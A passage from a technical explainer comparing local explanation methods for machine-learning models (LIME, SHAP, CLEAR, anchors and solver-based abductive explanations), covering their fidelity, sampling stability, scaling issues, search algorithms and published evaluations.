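| Pima (diabetes) | 20 | 57 | 77 |
| Credit-card default | 12 | 39 | 55 |
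| Breast cancer | 14 | 54 | 81 |

The last column is biased in CLEAR's favor, because the regression data there includes the points where the classification flips, at ten times the normal weight, and the test uses those same points as the correct answers. The middle column is a fairer comparison, and CLEAR still leads there by about 42 percentage points on average. White and d'Avila Garcez acknowledge that LIME's designers didn't intend it for estimating distances to a boundary. CLEAR also had the advantage of curved terms, but it stayed well ahead of LIME without them.

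The credit-card results also show that an explanation can match the model exactly at x and still misjudge the distance to the decision boundary. Every CLEAR regression in the table passed through x, but 61% of the middle column's distance estimates for that dataset were off by 0.25 or more. LIME gave the correct class for over 94% of the test inputs in the same dataset, but only 12% of its distance estimates were accurate enough.

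Newer studies have mostly compared LIME with the model around x, not at x. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) introduces HF-LIME, which draws its samples from a ball around x and replaces LIME's single straight line with a more flexible formula, multivariate adaptive regression splines. On diabetes and wine data, with three types of model, HF-LIME had smaller and less variable errors near x than LIME. The improvement was statistically significant for every dataset and model type, though HF-LIME's own developers ran the test.

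*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) tested explanations of positive predictions by using them to make predictions on new data. A false positive was an input that the explanation predicted as positive but the model classified as negative. LIME's false positive rate was 19.78% on the FICO credit data, 15.71% on German credit data and 3.33% on a loan dataset. The other explanations tested had no false positives, but they took their conditions from the model's own rules.

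*Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) lists several possible causes of these errors, including altered inputs that represent the neighbourhood badly, a fitted formula that is too simple, and features that can't express what the model responds to. For example, if a model labels photographs "retro" because they are sepia, LIME can't show this by switching patches of the image on and off, because every patch is sepia. According to *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026), researchers who modify LIME have concentrated on the choice of formula. A more flexible formula will often come closer to f(x), but it matches f(x) exactly only if it fits the data perfectly at x or, as in CLEAR, is constrained to equal f(x) there.

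### What happens when a chart shows only the largest contributions

A SHAP explanation of a model with 200 features has 200 contributions, too many for most readers, so people often look only at the largest few. Those few usually don't add up to the prediction. In the loan example, a chart with only one of the two contributions would show 0 + 1.5 = 1.5, which is below the lender's threshold of 2, and would imply that the lender refused an applicant it had approved.

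LIME loses less in this example because it refits the line after choosing its features. Its one-feature line predicted 2, which is still an approval, because the intercept rose to 0.5 and made up for part of what was missing. SHAP's remaining contributions don't change when someone hides the others. A chart can restore the sum by adding one bar for all the hidden features combined, but the reader then can't see what makes up that bar. A small gap doesn't prove that the hidden features were unimportant, since contributions of 2 and −2 would cancel out.

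Amparore and colleagues measured this loss with a software framework called LEAF. Their measure of point agreement, local concordance, is

$$\max\big(0,\; 1-|f(x)-g(x)|\big)$$

where g keeps only the K features that the user sees. A score of 1 is a perfect match. They also measured local fidelity, the agreement between the classifications of the explanation and the model over altered inputs near x.

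In their detailed example, Amparore and colleagues used a random forest to predict whether someone was a frequent consumer of caffeine from ten features, mainly personality traits. The forest gave one person a probability of 0.72. They generated 50 explanations of this prediction with each method and kept four features.

| Measure | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Local concordance | 0.78 | 0.949 |
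| Local fidelity | 0.762 | 0.375 |

LIME's concordance of 0.78 means its line differed from the forest's output by about 0.22 on average. SHAP's four contributions totaled 0.67, so the cut introduced an error of 0.05. As in the loan example, SHAP was closer to the model at x, and LIME was closer in the surrounding region.

There are two reasons not to read too much into SHAP's low fidelity score of 0.375. Amparore and colleagues drew the nearby inputs in the same way LIME does, which they admit could favour LIME. They also had to turn SHAP's contributions into a line, so the score partly reflects that conversion. They divided each contribution by the difference between the feature's value in x and its baseline value. If five years in a job contribute 4 points compared with a baseline of three years, this gives a slope of 2 points per year. But the contribution only describes the effect of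 replacing three years with five. White and d'Avila Garcez likewise argue that Shapley values can't be used to estimate the effect of changing a numerical feature by a particular amount.

The wider experiment covered four datasets and six types of model, with 100 inputs in each test and 50 explanations of each input. On the caffeine data, SHAP's concordance rose for every type of model as K increased, as expected when fewer contributions are missing. LIME's concordance stayed low for neural networks, support vector machines and nearest-neighbour models even at high K. SHAP did worse on the other three datasets, which had 15, 30 and 279 features. Amparore and colleagues connect this to Kernel SHAP's use of sampling when there are many features. The omitted contributions probably matter more, because Kernel SHAP's constraint keeps the complete sum exact whatever the sample, and an explanation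 limited to four or eight features leaves out most of the 279.

*REVEL Framework to measure Local Linear Explanations for black-box models* (2022) later adopted the same three-way division for image classifiers. It scores an explanation separately at x, near x, and at the closest input that the model classifies differently.

### Reading contributions on the wrong scale

Many classifiers calculate a score in log-odds and then convert it to a probability. The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), so 10% is about −2.2, 50% is 0 and 90% is about 2.2. *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023) recommends explaining the log-odds because probabilities generally don't add up across features. The contributions then satisfy local accuracy for the log-odds but not for the probability the user sees.

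Suppose the base value is 0 in log-odds and two features contribute 1 each. The total is 2, which corresponds to a probability of 88%. A reader who took the contributions for probabilities would start at 50%, add 100 percentage points twice and arrive at 250%. That result is obviously wrong, but a reader could more easily miss that the two equal contributions raise the probability by different amounts. The first raises it from 50% to 73%, and the second from 73% to 88%.

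The same contribution to the log-odds can also change the probability by different amounts for different people. In an example from *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (2024), a change in one feature multiplies a person's odds by five, which always adds about 1.6 to the log-odds. This raises Alice's probability from 10% to about 36%. It would raise a probability of 50% to 83%, and a probability of 90% to 98%.

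Converting the base value doesn't solve the problem either. If the background consists of two applicants with probabilities of 10% and 50%, their average log-odds corresponds to 25%, but their average probability is 30%. An explanation of the probability therefore starts from a different value, and can also rank the features differently. When *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) converted the explanations of a tree model from log-odds to probabilities, the order of the most important features changed. The lender's decision doesn't settle which scale is right. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) points out that any threshold on the log-odds has an equivalent threshold on the probability, so the lender would approve the same people with either.

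Models that predict a quantity can have a simpler version of this problem. In *Privacy-preserving ground-truth data for evaluating additive feature attribution in regression models*, which studies predictions of flight delays, Islam, Weber and colleagues (2025) warn that standardising the data can easily break the sum on the original scale. For example, if the average delay is 10 minutes and the standard deviation is 20, a standardised prediction of 1.5 means 40 minutes, but contributions of 1 and 0.5 add up to 1.5. Because this conversion is linear, we can repair the explanation exactly by multiplying each contribution by 20 and using 10 minutes as the base value. The contributions are then 20 and 10 minutes, which add up to 40 with the base value. No single multiplier works for log-odds, because the conversion to probability is nonlinear.

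### When the sum is exact but the contributions are wrong

Kernel SHAP can also have the opposite problem, where the total is correct but the individual contributions are far from their Shapley values. Suppose that its sample for the loan model happens to include the applicant with only steady income three times as often as the one with only low debt. The constraint still sets φ₂ to 3 − φ₁, and the program minimises

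3(1 − φ₁)² + (φ₁ − 2)²

which gives contributions of 1.25 for steady income and 1.75 for low debt. They add up to 3, like the correct values of 1.5 and 1.5.

*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) describes standard implementations that use very large weights instead of infinite ones. This leaves a negligible gap in the sum, but errors in how the program divides the total among the features can be many orders of magnitude larger.

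*Shapley Values* (2025) studied these errors in a model with four features, which has only 14 feature combinations besides the empty and full sets, few enough to calculate the exact answer. The study ran Kernel SHAP 1,000 times at each of several sample sizes and tracked the error and spread of three contributions, since the constraint determines the fourth. For additive models, Kernel SHAP recovers the contributions exactly once the sample contains enough different combinations.

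The number of samples needed depends on the number of features, n. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) analyses the contributions after subtracting their average, which leaves exactly the part that the sum doesn't determine. It divides the estimation error into a main term and a remainder. Under certain assumptions about the model's outputs, the remainder doesn't dominate if the sample grows in proportion to n(log n)⁴ for Kernel SHAP, or n(log n)² for a variant called LeverageSHAP. Because the constants are unknown, these results don't give the sample size needed for a particular model.

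A more practical test is to run the explanation again with a new sample. Amparore and colleagues did this by comparing the sets of top features from repeated explanations of the same input. Their score divides the number of features that two sets share by the number that appear in either, so two sets of four with three features in common score 3/5. By default, the SHAP software they tested ran the model on at most 2,048 combinations of features plus two for each feature, which is enough to cover every combination only when there are 11 features or fewer. SHAP gave the same set every time on the caffeine data, which has ten features, but its sets varied from run to run on the three larger datasets. They concluded that SHAP was in general no more stable than LIME.

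## What does an anchor guarantee, and how is it found?

An anchor lists some of the features of x and leaves out the rest, because changing the rest would rarely change the prediction. Sarpong and Commey treat anchors as a boundary case in their survey of additive explanations, since the method draws altered inputs much as LIME does but returns a rule, with no feature contributions to add up. The method guarantees agreement with the model to different degrees, depending on whether that means agreement at x, for most of the inputs the anchor covers, or only as far as a sample can show.

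### Agreement at x, precision and confidence

Ribeiro and colleagues define a rule A as an anchor for x if A is true of x and

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(z \mid A)}\big[\mathbf{1}[f(z)=f(x)]\big] \ge \tau$$

D is the perturbation distribution, and D(z|A) is D restricted to inputs that satisfy the rule. The inner bracket is 1 if the model gives z the same prediction as x and 0 if it doesn't, so its average over D(z|A) is the rule's precision. The threshold, τ, was 0.95 in the paper's experiments.

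Even a bad rule has point agreement if it is built from x's own features and the model's prediction for x. "If low debt, then approve" agrees with the loan model at x. So does the empty rule, which has no conditions and predicts approval for everyone, though it is as uninformative as the constant function that matched the applicant's score.

The precision requirement adds agreement across a region, the set of inputs that satisfy the rule. The model must give the same prediction for at least 95% of the draws from this region. LIME also has a region, but it depends on a kernel width that readers usually don't see. With an anchor, a reader can tell whether the explanation applies to another applicant by checking the rule's conditions.

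Nobody can calculate the exact precision for an arbitrary model and distribution, so the search estimates it from a sample, and a lucky sample can make a poor rule look good. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore require

$$P(\text{prec}(A) \ge \tau) \ge 1-\delta$$

with δ = 0.05. Both τ and 1 − δ are then 95%, but they limit different errors. The precision threshold allows one exception in 20 among the inputs that the rule covers. The confidence level allows for sampling error, so in up to one search in 20 the accepted rule may have more exceptions than that.

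A rule that lists every feature of x could meet all these requirements, yet it would apply to almost nothing except x. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), an earlier workshop paper, called such a rule "perfectly precise (yet useless)". The 2018 method therefore looks for the rule with the highest coverage among those that pass the precision test.

### One model, two anchors

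In the loan example, suppose half the draws have a steady income, independently of debt. The table compares two distributions, one in which 96% of draws have low debt and one in which half do.

| Conditions for "approve" | Precision (96% low debt) | Coverage (96% low debt) | Precision (50% low debt) | Coverage (50% low debt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Steady income | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
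| Low debt | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Steady income and low debt | 1 | 0.48 | 1 | 0.25 |

As before, "steady income" passes the 0.95 threshold only when 96% of the draws have low debt. It is the anchor in that case because it has slightly more coverage than the two-condition rule. Under the other distribution, the anchor for the same model and applicant must also include low debt. The lender would refuse someone with a steady income and high debt in both cases, but such people are so rare in the first distribution that "steady income" passes despite being wrong about them. Checking every input that the rule covers would reveal the error.

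A rule's measured precision also depends on how the program draws inputs that satisfy the rule. Strictly, D(z|A) means drawing from D and keeping only the inputs that satisfy A. For tables, Ribeiro and colleagues instead picked rows at random and overwrote the features named in the rule. The two procedures give the same precision when the features are independent, but they can differ otherwise. Suppose half of all applicants have a steady income, and 96% of them have low debt, compared with 24% of the others. If we select real applicants with a steady income, the rule "steady income" has a precision of 0.96. If we pick applicants at random and overwrite their income, its precision is only 0.60, the share of all applicants with low debt, and the rule fails.

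A distribution can also include inputs that nobody would submit. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a system that answers questions about pictures. For one photograph of a dog, they found the anchor "What", meaning that the system would almost always answer "dog" if a question contained that word. It gave that answer to the sampled question "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?" This is useful evidence that the system's answers depended very little on the rest of the question. But the 95% threshold applies to a mixture that includes such questions, and the precision for questions people really ask could be higher or lower.

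### How the search builds a rule

With M features, there are 2^M possible sets of conditions, which is usually too many to test. The simplest search is greedy. It starts with the empty rule and makes one candidate for each feature of x by adding that feature's value as a condition. It then estimates the precision of each candidate and keeps the best one. If that rule doesn't meet the threshold, the search adds another condition in the same way.

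Running the model on altered inputs takes most of the computation, so the search is designed to avoid unnecessary runs on candidate rules that are clearly bad. Ribeiro and colleagues treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. Each candidate rule is a machine. To play it, the program draws an input that satisfies the rule and runs the model. The reward is 1 if the prediction matches f(x) and 0 otherwise.

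Ribeiro and colleagues choose among candidate anchors with KL-LUCB, an algorithm from Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan's *Information Complexity in Bandit Subset Selection* (2013). The algorithm keeps a lower and an upper confidence bound on each candidate's precision. At each step, it draws more inputs for the candidate with the highest estimated precision and for whichever other candidate has the highest upper bound. It stops when that upper bound is no more than a tolerance, ε, above the first candidate's lower bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen candidate's true precision is then within ε of the best candidate's. Ribeiro and colleagues set ε to 0.1, so the chosen candidate may be up to 10 percentage points less precise than the best one.

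Winning this comparison doesn't make a rule an anchor, because all the candidates may be poor. The search therefore keeps sampling until the winner's lower bound is above τ, in which case the rule passes, or its upper bound is below τ, in which case it fails. If a share p̂ of n draws have matched so far, the bounds are the lowest and highest values of q for which

$$n\left[\hat p \ln\frac{\hat p}{q} + (1-\hat p)\ln\frac{1-\hat p}{1-q}\right] \le \beta$$

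The bracketed term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the "KL" in the algorithm's name. It measures how poorly a true precision of q would fit the observed share p̂. A larger β gives wider bounds and more confidence. In Alibi, a library of explanation methods from the software company Seldon, β for this test is ln(1/δ) when the search is greedy, or about 3 for δ = 0.05.

Suppose 96 of the first 100 draws for "steady income" in the loan example are approved. The estimate is above 0.95, but the formula gives a lower bound of only about 0.89, so the search has to continue. If the share stays at 96%, the lower bound doesn't pass 0.95 until about 2,700 draws. A rule with no exceptions would need only 59 draws. If half the draws are refused, four draws are enough to bring the upper bound below 0.95 and reject the rule. The search is therefore slowest for rules whose precision is close to the threshold.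 For cases that take too long, Ribeiro and colleagues suggest a larger ε or δ, or a cap on the number of samples.

### Why the search keeps several rules at once

A greedy search can't undo a bad choice, and it stops at the first rule that passes, even if a longer rule would have more coverage. For example, suppose another lender approves anyone who has both a guarantor and savings, and also anyone who has a steady income, low debt and a clean record. Each of the first two features holds for 40% of the draws, each of the other three holds for 80%, and all five are independent. We want to explain the approval of an applicant who has all five.

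With only "guarantor" fixed, 70.7% of draws are approved, compared with 69.8% for "steady income". "Savings" ties with "guarantor", and the other two features tie with "steady income". A greedy search with exact precisions would therefore start with either "guarantor" or "savings", add the other, reach a precision of 1 and stop. That rule covers 16% of draws (0.4 × 0.4). The three-condition rule also has a precision of 1 but covers about 51% (0.8³).

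Beam search avoids this by keeping the B most precise candidates in each round instead of one. It extends each candidate by every unused condition in turn and again keeps the best B. It also records the rule with the highest coverage among those that have passed the test, and discards any candidate with less coverage than that rule, since adding conditions can never raise coverage. In the example, the search would record the guarantor rule in the second round but also keep "steady income and low debt", which covers 64%. Adding a clean record to it in the third round would produce the better anchor.

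Ribeiro and colleagues used B = 10 and reported that each explanation took from a few seconds to a few minutes. They left the question of how their settings affected the results for later work. Beam search can still miss the rule with the highest coverage, because it may drop the conditions that lead to it.

If no shorter rule qualifies, the search can always use the rule that lists all of x's features. Anchors become nearly this long when x is near the model's decision boundary. In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' examples, a model gave a 57% probability that a man earned more than $50,000, and nearly any change to his data reversed the prediction. His anchor included nine of his 12 features. They concede that the rule gives little insight beyond showing that he is near the boundary, and that a LIME explanation might be preferable.

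The search can also end immediately. If a lender approves 98% of all draws, the empty rule already has a precision of 0.98, so the anchor for any approved applicant has no conditions. Alibi's documentation warns that this can happen with very imbalanced datasets.

### Where software relaxes the test

The guarantee depends on the test a program applies. Alibi's code accepts a rule if its estimated precision is at least τ and the lower bound on its precision is above τ − 0.05. With τ = 0.95, the lower bound has to exceed only 0.90. In the loan example, this reduces the number of draws from about 2,700 to about 120, but the sample then supports only the claim that precision is above 0.90. A rule with a true precision of 0.93 will sometimes pass.

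Seldon's *anchor base*, the reference page for this code, also gives a default beam width of 1, which makes the search greedy. Users who want the search described in the 2018 paper have to raise the width. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022) reports that the program released by Ribeiro also departs from the paper when explaining text. The program looks for the shortest rule that passes instead of the one with the highest coverage, because calculating coverage can take a lot of computation and requires a collection of documents that may not be available.

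Even the last resort can fail for numerical features, because the programs divide them into ranges. A condition such as "age between 28 and 37" allows any age in that range. If the model changes its prediction at 30, a rule that includes every one of x's ranges may still have too many exceptions. According to Alibi's documentation, the program then returns the failed rule with the highest coverage. This rule has point agreement, since it is true of x, but it doesn't meet the definition of an anchor. Users should therefore check the reported precision before relying on a rule.

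### Are anchors "by construction faithful"?

Ribeiro and colleagues call anchors "by construction faithful" and contrast them with LIME explanations, which don't show how well they fit or where they apply. Taken literally, the phrase is true only of point agreement, which holds whatever the sample contains.

Anchors have high precision because the search tests candidate rules and rejects those that appear to fall short of the required precision. This is an advantage over LIME, which returns its line however badly it fits. The result depends on the perturbation distribution, the number of draws and the confidence level. A rule with a precision of 0.95 under one distribution can have a different precision under another, as the two loan distributions show.

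Neither kind of agreement shows what the model relies on. "Steady income" is a correct anchor under the first distribution, although the model uses debt for every applicant. A feature's presence in an anchor is stronger evidence than its absence, because the search usually adds a condition only if it improves precision. For a model that predicted whether released prisoners would be rearrested, one anchor was "male, black, 1 to 5 priors, not married, and crime not against property". Because race and gender featured prominently, Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that the model would be unfair if used for bail decisions. They are probably right, since the search built the rule by changing the model's inputs. However, Lopardo and colleagues found that sampling error can add a feature the model ignores to an anchor, so a single rule doesn't prove that the model uses race or gender.

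Ribeiro and colleagues make the further claim that anchors communicate the model's behaviour in a way that "virtually guarantees correct understanding". They tested this claim about people's understanding separately.

### The 2018 experiments

They began with simulated users, who applied explanations mechanically to new data. The three datasets concerned income, arrest after release from prison, and loan repayment. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression, an ensemble of 400 boosted trees and a small neural network. They generated explanations for a validation set and used them to predict each model's outputs on a test set.

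A simulated user applied an anchor only when its conditions held. One simulated LIME user applied every explanation to every input, while another applied an explanation only when its linear model gave a probability above a threshold. Ribeiro and colleagues used the test data to choose a threshold that would match the second user's precision to that of the anchors, so that they could compare the two on coverage. All figures in the table are percentages.

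| Dataset and model | Anchor precision | LIME precision, applied to everything | Anchor coverage | LIME coverage, tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, logistic regression | 95.6 | 81.0 | 10.7 | 21.6 |
| Income, boosted trees | 96.2 | 81.0 | 9.7 | 20.2 |
| Income, neural network | 95.6 | 79.6 | 7.6 | 17.3 |
| Re-arrest, logistic regression | 95.8 | 76.6 | 6.8 | 17.3 |
| Re-arrest, boosted trees | 94.8 | 71.7 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
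| Re-arrest, neural network | 93.4 | 65.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Loans, logistic regression | 99.7 | 80.2 | 28.6 | 12.2 |
| Loans, boosted trees | 99.3 | 79.9 | 28.4 | 9.1 |
| Loans, neural network | 96.7 | 77.0 | 16.6 | 5.4 |

The anchors' average precision was above 95% in seven of the nine cases and slightly below 95% in the other two. This is good evidence that, on average, the precision found in the search carried over to new data from the same source. Some individual anchors may have been much less precise.

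Most anchors applied to few inputs, though. For the neural network that predicted re-arrest, the average anchor covered about one test case in 90. LIME with a tuned threshold had higher coverage in five of the nine cases, although a real user couldn't tune it this way. The thresholds ranged from 67% to 91% and often differed greatly between models on the same dataset.

Several well-chosen anchors together can cover many more inputs than a single anchor. Ribeiro and colleagues greedily chose anchors to cover as many validation inputs as possible. For the boosted trees that predicted re-arrest, ten anchors covered about half of the test set, compared with 4.8% for an average single anchor. In their 2016 paper, which used simpler problems, two rules covered 65% of the income data and 81% of a hospital readmission dataset.

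The user study had 26 participants, all students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. For the income and re-arrest data, each participant looked at ten predictions without explanations, then saw one explanation, then a second. They predicted the model's output for ten random test cases before the explanations and again after each one. They saw LIME explanations for one dataset and anchors for the other. They also predicted a system's answers to 20 questions about each of two images, before and after seeing explanations.

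Participants were told to answer only if they were very confident and to choose "I don't know" otherwise. Each cell in the table shows the percentage of participants' answers that were correct, with the percentage of cases they answered in brackets.

| Explanation | Income | Re-arrest | Image 1 | Image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 (79.6) | 83.1 (63.5) | 61.5 (39.8) | 68.4 (30.8) |
| One from LIME | 68.3 (89.2) | 98.1 (55.4) | 57.5 (71.5) | 76.3 (54.2) |
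| One anchor | 100.0 (43.1) | 97.8 (24.6) | 93.0 (31.9) | 98.9 (27.3) |
| Two from LIME | 89.9 (78.5) | 72.9 (63.1) | – | – |
| Two anchors | 87.4 (62.3) | 95.8 (45.4) | – | – |

Participants rarely gave a wrong answer with anchors, and they worked faster. On the income data, they took an average of 13 seconds per prediction after seeing one anchor and 28.5 seconds after seeing one LIME explanation. Afterwards, 21 of the 26 participants said they preferred anchors.

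But they also answered far fewer questions. We can estimate the share of all cases that they predicted correctly by multiplying the two percentages in each cell. On the income data, this gives about 43% with one anchor and 61% with one LIME explanation, although with LIME they were wrong in about 28% of cases. On the re-arrest data, participants who had seen one explanation were as precise with LIME as with anchors, and they answered more than twice as many cases with LIME. An anchor therefore seems most useful when a wrong prediction is much worse than no prediction.

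Later tests were less favourable. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured whether five methods, including LIME and anchors, helped people predict a model's behaviour on new inputs. They found clear evidence of a benefit only for LIME on tabular data and for their own prototype method in a test with altered inputs. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) reports that, in their text results, none of the five methods definitively helped people who had seen explanations only while learning about the model. Hase and Bansal also found that people's ratings of explanations didn't predict how much the explanations helped them, so the 21 votes for anchors in the earlier study are weak evidence of their value.

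### What the search selects in text

Lopardo and colleagues gave the first theoretical analysis of anchors. They studied classifiers that represent a document by how often each word occurs, with more weight on words that are rare in other documents. To simplify the mathematics, they assumed the search checks every possible rule. They then compared their theoretical predictions with the output of the program Ribeiro released.

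By default, that program replaces each word outside the rule with probability ½, using a placeholder that the classifier doesn't recognise. For the classifiers in the analysis, this is the same as deleting the word. The 2018 paper describes a different perturbation distribution, which replaces words with similar ones. The program's sentences often make no sense, but Lopardo and colleagues found that their results also held when a language model filled the gaps.

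One of their examples is a classifier that labels a review positive if it contains both "very" and "good". For the review "Food is very good!", the anchor is "very" and "good", as one would hope. But if "very" occurs m times, the program deletes each copy independently, so at least one copy remains with probability

$$1-\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^m$$

This is also the precision of the rule "good" by itself, which is 0.9375 for four copies of "very" and 0.96875 for five. With a fifth "very", the shorter rule passes the 0.95 threshold, so "very" drops out of the anchor even though the classifier still requires it. The official program behaved this way in 100 runs, apart from some random variation. As in the loan example, the explanation omits a necessary condition because nearly all the draws satisfy it. LIME deletes all copies of a word together, so repeating a word doesn't have this effect.

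For linear classifiers, Lopardo and colleagues proved the more reassuring result that an anchor contains only words that push towards the prediction, though the proof uses an approximation to the precision and some assumptions about the classifier. The search ranks these words by their coefficient in the classifier times their rarity weight, and adds them from the top until the rule is precise enough.

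To test this, they trained a logistic model on each of three review datasets and compared its anchors with the top-ranked words. The average overlap, scored as in Amparore and colleagues' comparison of repeated explanations, was 0.69 for restaurant reviews, 0.35 for Yelp and 0.32 for IMDB, which is lower than the theory might suggest. For predictions with a probability below 0.75, the averages were higher, at 0.82, 0.80 and 0.59.

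The difference arises because a confident prediction stays the same even when many words are deleted, so many short rules pass the test. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) explain in *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* that the official program isn't designed to find the best of these rules and picks one at random. Two runs can therefore produce different anchors for the same review, both of which agree with the model at x and have high precision. A reader who sees only one might wrongly infer that its words matter more than those in the other.

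The same ranking also works fairly well for neural networks if we replace each word's coefficient with the network's gradient for that word. For networks with 3, 10 and 20 layers, the average overlap ranged from 0.45 to 0.76 over all positive predictions, and was usually higher for the less confident ones. Someone with access to the gradients could therefore often guess the anchor without running the search, but wouldn't have an estimate of its precision.

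The analysis also shows that if the search calculated precision exactly and checked every rule, an anchor would never contain a word that the classifier ignores. The official program and an exhaustive search that estimates precision from samples can both include such words, because random error can make them appear to help.

### Making the search faster

Finding an anchor is slow for large language models because each sample requires running the model again. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *MAnchors*, measured an average of 513 seconds to find one anchor for the sentiment predictions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Their method reduced this to 59 seconds, with 87% fewer samples, by reusing parts of earlier searches.

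MAnchors stores an unfinished rule from each completed search, saved at the point where the rule's precision reached 0.8. For a new input, it looks for a similar earlier one and replaces each condition in the stored rule with the most similar feature of the new input. For example, the condition "best" from one positive review might become "nice" in another. The search then continues from this rule instead of an empty rule, adding conditions until the precision reaches 0.95. If no earlier input is similar enough, the method runs a normal search and stores its unfinished rule.

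The adapted rule consists of the new input's own features, so point agreement is unaffected. It must also pass a precision test on draws made for the new input, so the method doesn't assume that a rule from one review works for another. Yu and colleagues found that precision was nearly the same as with the original search. The average rule for Llama 3 grew from 4.34 to 5.39 conditions, and its coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09, because some of the borrowed conditions fit the new input poorly and the search had to add others. Speedups were smaller for models that need little compute, ranging from 1.69 to 2.11 times for random forests, boosted trees, a small neural network and an image classifier.

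Yu and colleagues set δ to 0.6 for both methods and described this as consistent with the default settings for anchors. They define the required confidence as 1 − δ, so this setting requires only 40%, whereas the 2018 experiments required 95%. The speed comparison is still fair because both methods used the same setting, but both would probably take longer at 95% confidence.

*ReasonX* (2026) takes its rules from a decision tree trained to imitate the model, so it doesn't need a new search for each input. On 100 test inputs, these rules had higher average precision and coverage than anchors, and ReasonX was 10 to 100 times faster. Anchors were shorter on average, and the anchor search returned one for every input. ReasonX can return no rule when its tree's confidence in the classification is too low.

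## Does an anchor hold for every input it covers?

An anchor often doesn't hold for every input it covers. The anchor "If steady income, then approve" passed the precision test when high debt was rare, even though the lender refuses everyone with a steady income and high debt.

An abductive explanation is a stricter kind of rule that allows no exceptions. It is a minimal set of the input's feature values that fixes the prediction whatever values the other features take. In symbols, a set of features S fixes the prediction for x if

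$$\forall z:\;\Big(z_i = x_i \text{ for every } i \in S\Big) \rightarrow f(z)=f(x)$$

and S is minimal if removing any feature from it makes this statement false. The name comes from logic, where abduction means finding assumptions that would account for an observation. Here the observation is the prediction, and the assumptions are feature values.

The definition doesn't require choosing a perturbation distribution. But sampling can't show that a rule has no exceptions unless the sample includes every input the rule covers. For most models, the only practical way to show this is to prove it from the model's structure.

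### How a solver proves that there are no exceptions

A solver is a program that takes a list of constraints and either finds values that satisfy all of them or proves that no such values exist. To use one, we first write the model as constraints. The small network for the loan score needs two, with each feature equal to 1 if the applicant has it and 0 otherwise:

- r = max(0, income + debt − 1)
- score = income + debt + r

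To check the rule "steady income", we add the constraints income = 1 and score < 2, since the lender refuses anyone who scores below 2. The solver finds a counterexample with debt = 0 and a score of 1, which is an applicant whom the rule covers but the lender refuses. To check "steady income and low debt", we also fix debt = 1. The score is then 3, which contradicts score < 2, so there is no solution and the rule has no exceptions.

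We could have checked this model by trying all four applicants. But a model with 30 yes-or-no features has over a billion possible inputs, and a solver helps because it can rule out large groups of them at once.

To find an abductive explanation, the program starts with all of x's feature values, which together guarantee the prediction. It then frees one feature at a time and runs the solver to look for a counterexample. If the solver finds one, the program puts the feature back; otherwise the feature stays out. For the loan applicant, freeing steady income allows an applicant with an unsteady income, who scores 1, and freeing low debt allows one with high debt, who also scores 1. The program puts both features back, so the explanation is "steady income and low debt".

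One pass through the features is enough, because if freeing a feature allows a counterexample, that counterexample is still possible after the program frees other features.

The result can depend on the order in which features are freed. The other lender in the anchor example approved anyone with a guarantor and savings, and anyone with a steady income, low debt and a clean record. For an applicant with all five features, freeing the guarantor and savings first leaves the three-feature rule. Freeing any of the other three first leaves "guarantor and savings". Both are abductive explanations because neither can be shortened. Finding the shortest one is generally much harder, and the shortest isn't always the most useful. Here it covered far fewer draws than the longer rule.

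### A proof for seven small trees

*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) extended this approach to boosted trees. Each tree in these models adds a number to the score of one class, and the model predicts the class with the highest total. The solver needs one constraint for each path through a tree, requiring the tree to contribute the number at the end of the path if an input follows it. Further constraints add up the scores and compare them. For a numerical feature such as age, the encoding has one yes-or-no variable for each threshold the trees use.

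They illustrated it with a model that classifies animals, using one tree per class and one question per tree.

| Class | Question | Score if yes | Score if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amphibian | Tail? | −0.0547 | 0.0079 |
| Bird | Feathers? | 0.2853 | −0.0547 |
| Bug | Six legs? | 0.1842 | −0.0552 |
| Fish | Fins? | 0.1946 | −0.0549 |
| Invertebrate | Backbone? | −0.0550 | 0.1088 |
| Mammal | Milk? | 0.3615 | −0.0537 |
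| Reptile | Venomous? | 0.0290 | −0.0445 |

A bear produces milk, which gives "mammal" a score of 0.3615. No other class can score that much, so "milk" is a complete abductive explanation.

For a pit viper, which the model classifies as a reptile, the anchor was "no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins". A toad in the original dataset meets all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian because it has no tail and isn't venomous. Birds also meet the four conditions, and their feathers give "bird" a score of 0.2853. The rule could hardly be 95% precise on a sample with more than a few birds, so it is probably a poor anchor even by the usual test. The model doesn't use two of the features in the rule, hair and teeth.

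The solver's explanation for the pit viper was "no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail". This rule has no exceptions, but it omits venom, the only feature that affects the reptile score. When the six conditions hold, every other class scores below −0.05, so "reptile" wins even without venom, when its score is −0.0445. Freeing the features in a different order would keep venom and omit the tail, because the reptile score for a venomous animal is 0.0290, which beats the 0.0079 that "amphibian" gets when there is no tail. The features in an abductive explanation are therefore provably sufficient for the prediction, but they aren't everything the model relies on.

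### How many anchors have counterexamples?

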